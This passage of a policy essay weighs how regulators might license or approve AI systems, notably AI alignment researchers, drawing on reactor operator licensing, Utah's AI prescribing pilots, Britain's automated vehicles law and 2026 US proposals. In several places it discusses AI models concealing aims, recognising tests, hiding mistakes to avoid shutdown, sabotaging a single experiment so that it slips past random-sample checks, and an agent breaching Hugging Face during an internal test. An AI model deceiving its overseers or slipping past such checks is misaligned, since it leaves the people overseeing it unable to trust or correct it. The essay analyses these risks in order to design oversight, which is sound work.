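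In practice, however, the copies may not stay identical. One may have spent a month building notes on a project while another started this morning with different instructions and tools. Approving the weights would not cover those differences. The operator precedent is useful again here because a reactor operator's licence is tied to a particular plant.

An overnight update is harder to handle under operator licensing, which depends on the person at work tomorrow being the one who passed the tests. A new model version is more like a new applicant. It could take the tests quickly, since a company can run thousands of questions in parallel and a program can mark those with known answers. The company could not speed up a period of supervised research in the same way if human experts had to read the work.

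Neither precedent deals well with a model that passes every examination but conceals its aims. Operator licensing relies partly on fear of prison, disgrace or their own death to motivate people to act safely. A company can shut a model down or retrain it, but a model that cared about this would have a reason to hide its mistakes, and one that didn't care would not be deterred. Equipment inspectors could return a model to an earlier state and repeat a situation with one detail changed, which no examiner can do with a person. This might expose some concealment, but not in a model that recognised every version as a test.

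### Licensing an AI as a medical practitioner

The most developed proposal for treating AI as a licensed operator comes from medicine. By 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. But a single generative model can interpret a laboratory result, suggest a dose and answer a patient's questions, and one company may build the base model while another trains it further. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) therefore proposed licensing such systems roughly as states license clinicians.

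A summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how licensing a clinical AI system could parallel licensing a clinician. The system would first pass "AI national board examinations" in defined skills, then complete a supervised "residency" at an accredited centre. Its licence would list what it could do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Hospitals could restrict it further, just as they decide which procedures a licensed surgeon may perform. It would retake updated tests every year, and a digital board could put it on probation, demand a software patch or revoke its licence. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for riskier functions, and the developer would become liable for less risky ones as the system gained autonomy in them.

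Even the licensing proposal described in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025) borrows from equipment approval. The FDA could still assess products before they reached the market, and a patch is a way to fix a product. The developer would get the licence for the base model, so one licence could cover many copies.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more specific licensing proposal in April 2026. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI with the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialist examinations. It would then treat a set number of patients in that clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its licence would last one or two years and cover a defined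 role there, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone. A new federal office would run the scheme.

That renewal period seems too long when companies replace their models every few months. A yearly licence would have to lapse, or at least trigger new tests, whenever the company changed the model.

The supporters of licensing also disagree about examinations. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that passing a board-style examination "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model can do very well and still invent facts, flatter the user or respond erratically in real use. He wants tests designed for those faults. Bergman's scheme would catch some of them during supervised practice, but Bressman seems right about the written test. A median score is informative about a medical student partly because it comes with years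 of supervised training. Alignment research has no licensing examination for people, so a regulator would have no human median for comparison.

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and find its flexibility attractive. They also think it leaves open the difficult question of liability, and doubt whether boards like those that license doctors would have the expertise to judge AI.

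### Utah's prescription pilots

In January 2026, Utah became the first state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. Doctronic's system offers 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass unusual cases to a doctor.

Utah allowed the software to operate under an agreement with the company, not a licence, using a 2024 law that lets the state suspend particular rules for a trial. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample. The state receives monthly reports and can modify or cancel the trial.

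Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the numbers as 250 doctor-approved renewals for each class of drug, followed eventually by a sample of about 10%. By the failure-free formula, 250 renewals without a serious error would show with 95% confidence only that such errors affect fewer than about 1.2% of renewals in that class. The sample is better at catching habits than single events. If the system made the same error with 30 patients, the chance that at least one of them would be in the sample is

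1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

but an error that happened once would have only a 10% chance of being in it. For repeat prescriptions that may be good enough. An AI researcher that sabotaged one crucial experiment would have a 90% chance of escaping the same check.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that after five months, the system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding on the rest. So in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, the system would have renewed a prescription that a doctor was not yet ready to renew. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and the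 company had rated none of the disagreements it reported as more than a minor to moderate risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Agreement is also an ambiguous measure. Suppose that the AI makes the right yes-or-no decision 99% of the time, the doctor does so 92% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree in

0.99 × 0.92 + 0.01 × 0.08 ≈ 91%

of cases. The answer is the same if the doctor is right 99% of the time and the AI 92%. Someone has to find out who was right when they disagreed, which Utah tries to do by analysing those cases. The doctors also based their decisions on information that the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed a question it failed to ask.

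Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state in April to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that every renewal requires clinical judgment, and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, saying that a doctor still reviewed every decision. That answer was reasonable for the first phase but did not address the board's doubts about the later ones. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, objects that human review in such trials becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In commentary described by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about the company's responsibility for injuries and warned that vendors might later make significant changes with less scrutiny.

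According to *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel expects autonomous AI to outperform clinicians at diagnosis and at recommending treatment, and thinks human oversight could then make results worse. If that happened in alignment research, a rule requiring human approval might block good work, but removing the rule would require other evidence that the AI had become the better judge.

The choice between practitioner and device also determines who regulates the system and what evidence they can demand. Utah treats prescribing as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but Bressman reads the FDA's own guidance as making this software a medical device, which would bring it under federal law. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* also raises the question of whether federal law requires a licensed practitioner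 to do the prescribing.

In October 2026, Utah announced three more clinical pilots. One lets an app from Nolla Health issue first-time prescriptions for acne treatments. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that two doctors review each prescription at first. The app can move to the next phase only if it agrees with them at least 95% of the time and never misses a case that it should have stopped or referred immediately. Doctronic's 91% would not meet that standard, though Doctronic operates under a separate agreement. The new agreements do not protect against liability. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa have advanced bills to create actual licensing systems for autonomous medical AI.

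### Automated vehicles in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines the precedents more deliberately by applying a human operator's standard to a machine. The government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally without anyone monitoring the road. The government must also publish safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

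Each vehicle is authorised rather than given a driving licence, and has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. This company must be reputable, financially sound and competent. A person in the vehicle who can take over when asked generally cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself. If there is no such person, a separately licensed operator, which may be the same company as the self-driving entity, must oversee the journey and respond to problems. The government can fine the companies and suspend an authorisation, and withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime.

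In June 2025 the government said it would implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026. On that timetable, it will be some years before anyone knows how well the scheme works.

An AI researcher would fit this division of responsibility better than the test of competence. Its developer could answer for the model and the organisation using it could answer for the research, even if they were the same company. The competence test for automated vehicles can draw on traffic law, which specifies much of what a vehicle must do, and on decades of insurance and police data on how often human drivers crash. There are no comparable rules or data yet for defining a "careful and competent alignment researcher".

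### Reactors that do not depend on their operators

The NRC has recently relaxed operator licensing for some future reactors. Part 53 of its regulations, an optional set of rules for new plants, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It creates a category of plant that can control accidents without human help. Under the text in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, the applicant has to show that:

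- the plant meets the safety criteria without anyone taking action
- the risk analysis confirms this
- no function required for safety depends on a person
- human error cannot disable the safety features, and nobody has to operate them by hand if equipment fails
- layered protection does not depend on any important human action.

People still run such a plant, but they no longer need individual licences from the NRC. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants a general licence to anyone whose job may involve working the controls. The plant itself trains and examines these operators under programmes the NRC has approved, and an NRC representative may attend the examinations. The NRC can still suspend an individual operator. The rule is plainly written for people, since operators must not be under the influence of alcohol and must report a felony conviction within 30 days.

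Automation gets only a small part of the operator's authority. In load following, a reactor's power rises and falls with demand for electricity. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows an automated system to refuse a demand when meeting it could be unsafe, but a licensed person must still approve any emergency departure from the plant's licence conditions.

The NRC relaxed these rules for plants whose safety no longer depends on anyone's judgment during an accident, not because a machine had shown good judgment. Alignment research on small models could qualify on similar grounds if people tested the results separately, but a verdict that a powerful model is safe to release could not, because the verdict is itself one of the safeguards.

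### Approving the organisation

Utah, Britain and the NRC all place duties on an organisation as well as on a machine or a person. A regulator could mainly approve the company that uses an AI researcher. The company stays the same when the model changes, and it controls the model's copies, their tools and the records of what they did. A court can fine the company and imprison its managers. In medicine, Bergman would expect a hospital to test an AI tool on its own patients, whatever the vendor reported. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for detecting a dangerous reaction to infection, which performed much worse in an outside study in 2021 than its developer had claimed.

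Penalties after the event would not be enough, though. Suppose a precaution costs a company $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $100 billion to society. But a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it only $1 billion in expected losses, and a company that cared only about money would not take it. This is a reason to require the precaution before the work starts.

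However, a regulator that approves a company learns little about the judgment of any particular model. The FAA had approved Boeing's unit of in-house reviewers, and the flawed MCAS software still went into passenger service. An AI company would have a further weakness if AI systems wrote and marked its tests and investigated its failures. The NRC can let a plant examine its own operators because the examiners are people whose competence the NRC can assess separately. If most of the examiners were copies of the model being examined, the regulator would have to judge the model before it could decide whether to trust the company.

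## What prior approval of AI alignment researchers would require

To approve an AI researcher, or the company that uses one, a regulator would need authority over what happens inside an AI laboratory. People have proposed approval schemes for advanced AI since at least 2023, but most would apply only when a company releases a model to the public.

### Proposals to approve AI models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers how to regulate the most capable general-purpose AI models, which might have dangerous abilities. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argues that such abilities can appear unexpectedly, that companies can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. It calls for safety standards, reporting rules that would let regulators see what developers are doing, and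 a way to enforce compliance. One option is to require a licence to deploy a model, and potentially to develop one.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed scheme based mainly on the FAA's type certificates. Before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, a company would need a training authorisation. It would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities would develop and show that agreed safety and security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment, called the certification basis, and the company would plan experiments to meet each one. If the results were satisfactory, the regulator would issue a card setting out the conditions for legal deployment. One of the main difficulties *Certified Safe* identifies is that a company might deploy a model without permission, for example internally.

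Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they pointed out that the product a regulator would be approving is hard to define and that the possible harms are deeply uncertain. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, argued that safety cases could be useful for both companies' own decisions and regulation, but needed more work before they could inform major decisions.

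A safety case would suit an AI researcher better than a fixed list of tests, because the company would have to argue that the system is safe for one particular use. A company could also write a safety case for a training run. The company would have to show that the model could not escape or do serious harm during training, before knowing what abilities the model would acquire.

### The American reviews of 2026

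On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which companies could let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received them. The framework expressly gave the government no power to require a licence.

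Later that month, the commerce secretary placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, after Amazon researchers bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. TechCentral reports that Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide. Anthropic restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said followed no rules or protocol.

The heads of the AI companies wanted something more predictable. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal agency like the FAA with the power to block unsafe models. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the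 United States. The government's own framework was nearly final by the end of July. However, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether they were truly voluntary.

Congress also began to consider mandatory rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. By December there were three more serious proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.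 Hashim and colleagues consider this roughly what the administration already does in practice.

None of the three is law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. But Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override could need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

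### Models that never leave the laboratory

A company would use an AI alignment researcher on its own servers, often to study models it had not released, so a rule that covers only releases might never apply to it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, has a similar limit. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill's sponsors introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That agent had used an unreleased model, and the breach began during an internal test.

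A review before release could widen the gap between the models a company uses and the models the public can see. While waiting for permission to sell a model, the company could use it to build the next one.

Some laws and proposals cover developers' internal use of their own models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments, but they don't need its permission to use the models.

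On November 18, California released recommendations that go much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), companies would need independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, comes closest to prior approval of an AI researcher. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, could limit how fast a company's models improved and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" over their development. That would in effect let it ban fully automated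 AI research. Most of these powers would take effect only after 18 months.

On November 30, Amodei outlined five elements for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improvement. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Some members of Congress want a ban on superintelligent AI instead.

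A different approach would license the company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal that would require every AI company to hold a public charter, reapproved every ten years, and its executives to certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury.

None of these proposals appears to license AI systems to do alignment research. They concern models, companies or the pace of development. The SAFE AI Act might still provide a starting point, because an office that can require human oversight could also decide when an AI system may work with less of it.

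### A hypothetical application

Suppose a company asks a regulator to let an AI system decide whether a training method is safe to use. The application and its numbers are hypothetical.

The system would judge methods for training small models that do office work, such as a new set of examples or a new way of scoring answers. It could test a method by training copies of a small model, then approve the method or send it to human experts. It would have no internet access, and it could not judge a method that another copy of itself had proposed or that the company meant to use on the system's successor.

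The company could write this scope today. Defining "safe" would be harder. The application might list 20 kinds of behaviour, such as deception and obeying hidden instructions, and set a limit on how much worse each could get. But a method could do damage that nobody had thought to list, as training on insecure code did to GPT-4o.

As evidence, the company would test the system on methods whose effects experts had already established. Insecure code could be one of the harmful examples. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses at most 1% of harmful methods, it would have to catch all 299 harmful examples in a test. Researchers have published some suitable examples, but collecting 299 independent ones would be a large project. Even a perfect score would not show that the system was honest, because it might have recognised the test.

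If the system did perform that well, it could save a lot of work. Suppose the company considers 1,000 methods a year, 50 of them harmful, and the system also sends a tenth of the harmless ones to people. Then

harmful methods approved = 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year

methods for people to review = 49.5 + 950 × 0.1 ≈ 145 a year

The experts would have about 85% less to review, and the system would approve one harmful method every two years on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one bad method can do. The company could probably notice the problem in a small office model and retrain it.

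As a backup, a separate team would train two small models for each approved method, one with it and one without, and compare them on tests that the system had never seen. If the model trained with the new method seemed worse, the company would keep its old training method, so a false alarm would do little harm, like an unnecessary reactor shutdown. This backup would miss harms that appear only in larger models or that the trained model conceals.

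The company would record a digital fingerprint of the weights. New weights or a new tool would require another application, while new instructions would require the system to repeat the tests with fresh examples.

During a six-month supervised period, experts would decide every case before seeing the system's answer. This would reveal practical problems, such as a tendency to approve any method with an impressive write-up. It would provide weaker evidence about rare mistakes, because only 25 or so of about 500 methods would be harmful. Catching all 25 would show only that the system misses fewer than about 11% of harmful methods.

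The regulator would suspend the approval if:

- the system had approved a method that turned out to be harmful
- the system had tampered with a test or record
- the company had changed the system without reporting it
- test examples had leaked into its training data.

A suspension would cover every copy of the system. The company would also have to recheck the methods the system had approved and the models trained with them.

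| Part of the application | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the task | Available now | None for small models |
| Definition of a safe method | Partly available | Harms nobody has listed |
| Evidence of accurate verdicts | Partly available | Too few methods with known effects |
| Evidence of honesty outside tests | Missing | No reliable way to detect a hidden aim |
| Backup | Partly available | Harms that appear only in larger models or that a model conceals |
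| Rules for changes | Available now | Tests must be replaced regularly |
| Supervised period | Available now | Few harmful cases |
| Suspension | Partly available | No regulator with clear authority over this work |

A regulator with the necessary powers might reasonably approve this application once the company had collected enough examples, because people could find and correct most mistakes later. If the company wanted the same system to judge training methods for its most powerful model, the lack of evidence that the system is honest would be a good reason to refuse, because one dishonest verdict could help produce a dangerous successor and the trials on small models might not reveal the danger.

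### Standards, expertise and time

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) that the government had in effect created a licensing system for AI models, and that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence. He expected that without a standard, officials would refuse every request for a general release. He also doubted that they could write a good standard soon, since one published that day might be irrelevant by September. The piece carries a note that it does not represent OpenAI's views. Amodei has made a related argument for starting with transparency laws, which is that rules written too early might impose pointless work and miss the most important risks.

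This is a serious objection to licensing every kind of AI research at once, but it is less convincing against a narrow approval. The NRC licensed the Arkansas computers four years before the first joint standard for such systems, by working through issues specific to that plant. The FAA and Collins Aerospace likewise agreed on evidence for one small network without a general standard for machine learning. The certification basis in *Certified Safe* would work similarly, and the company would know the requirements before it ran the experiments. But the staff at Arkansas knew what the computers were supposed to calculate. There is no comparable criterion for judging whether a frontier model is scheming, and negotiating with the applicant would not produce one.

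Ball also argues that people can learn what good safety practice looks like only from real use. A supervised period inside a company would provide some of that experience without a public release, though on a much smaller scale.

The regulator might also know much less than the applicant. Ball wrote that nobody he knew in the administration had experience with frontier AI, and that officials had hired a head of CAISI who did, then dismissed him within days. Outside organisations could help, but according to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

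Nuclear regulators dealt with a similar problem by bringing in experts. Canada's board hired Parnas, and the ACRS consulted Lipinski. A regulator can also require the applicant to explain its evidence and refuse approval if the explanation is inadequate, so its own staff need not be able to build the system. They do need to see the evidence, because without it even an expert may be little better able to judge the system than an amateur. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property.

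Reviews might also take too long. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and would require a new review after any substantial modification. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 drug law also set a deadline, giving the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

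Automatic permission when the regulator is late makes more sense for a product that customers are waiting for than for an AI researcher. Ball points out that companies recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, so a delay of weeks can be expensive. Delaying internal research also hurts a company, but human researchers can go on making the decisions, and the company can still sell its existing models.

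A fairly quick review would not necessarily create a growing backlog either. If a company trains a model every 75 days and each review takes 60, the regulator finishes one review before the next model arrives. The company's approved AI researcher is then always 60 days behind where it would otherwise be. Amodei has suggested a similar delay for a different reason. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. A 60-day review could fit within the wait he recommends.

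The six-month supervised period is harder to fit in. By the time it ended, the company would have trained two newer models, and the approved system might be judging methods for models more capable than itself. That may be tolerable for small office models, which change less in ways that matter, but it is another reason to keep the first approvals away from frontier models.

### Power and false confidence

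Ball's other main concern is who gets to use powerful AI. In June, at the government's request, OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. He thinks bad outcomes are much more likely if only a few groups have the best models, especially since those groups, including the government, would already be powerful. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has similarly warned that officials could use export controls against any AI company that became inconvenient, according to TechCentral.

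A licence for internal research would not by itself keep the public from using a model. It could limit concentrated power, because the company with the most capable unreleased model would have to explain to an outsider how it was using that model. But officials could also abuse their power to grant licences. They might let a favoured company automate its research first, or withhold approval from a company that had criticised them.

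Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make this harder. Anthropic's draft bill would go further. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control.

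Those limits would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but they are too strict for suspending an AI researcher. A system that had approved a harmful training method might not have put anyone in immediate danger, and the government would struggle to prove a billion-dollar risk. A regulator could instead suspend the system and let the company appeal afterwards, since people could make its decisions in the meantime.

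Even an honest and competent regulator might make things worse if approval led people to stop checking. Suppose that an unapproved system misses 2% of harmful training methods, and that wary human reviewers catch 80% of those. The share that gets through is

0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4%

Now suppose that the approval process improves the system, so that it misses only 1%, but the reviewers trust the certificate and catch only 40% of the misses:

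0.01 × 0.6 = 0.6%

The system is twice as good, yet half as many harmful methods again get through.

The paperwork could also mislead the regulator. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of companies' risk reports, but doesn't know how to specify a report that would be hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another for its own use. He also has doubts about tests, which the major companies already run before release, because testing does not by itself make a company act on the results.

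A regulator could reduce these risks by approving the system together with its human reviewers and backup, so that the company would lose the approval if it weakened either. The regulator could also test the reviewers by mixing methods known to be harmful with the ordinary ones, without telling them which were which. If the reviewers began to miss harmful methods they had previously caught, the regulator would know that the approval had made them less careful. The company would then have to go back to reviewing every case until the reviewers improved. The test would work only for the kinds of harm that people already know how to plant.
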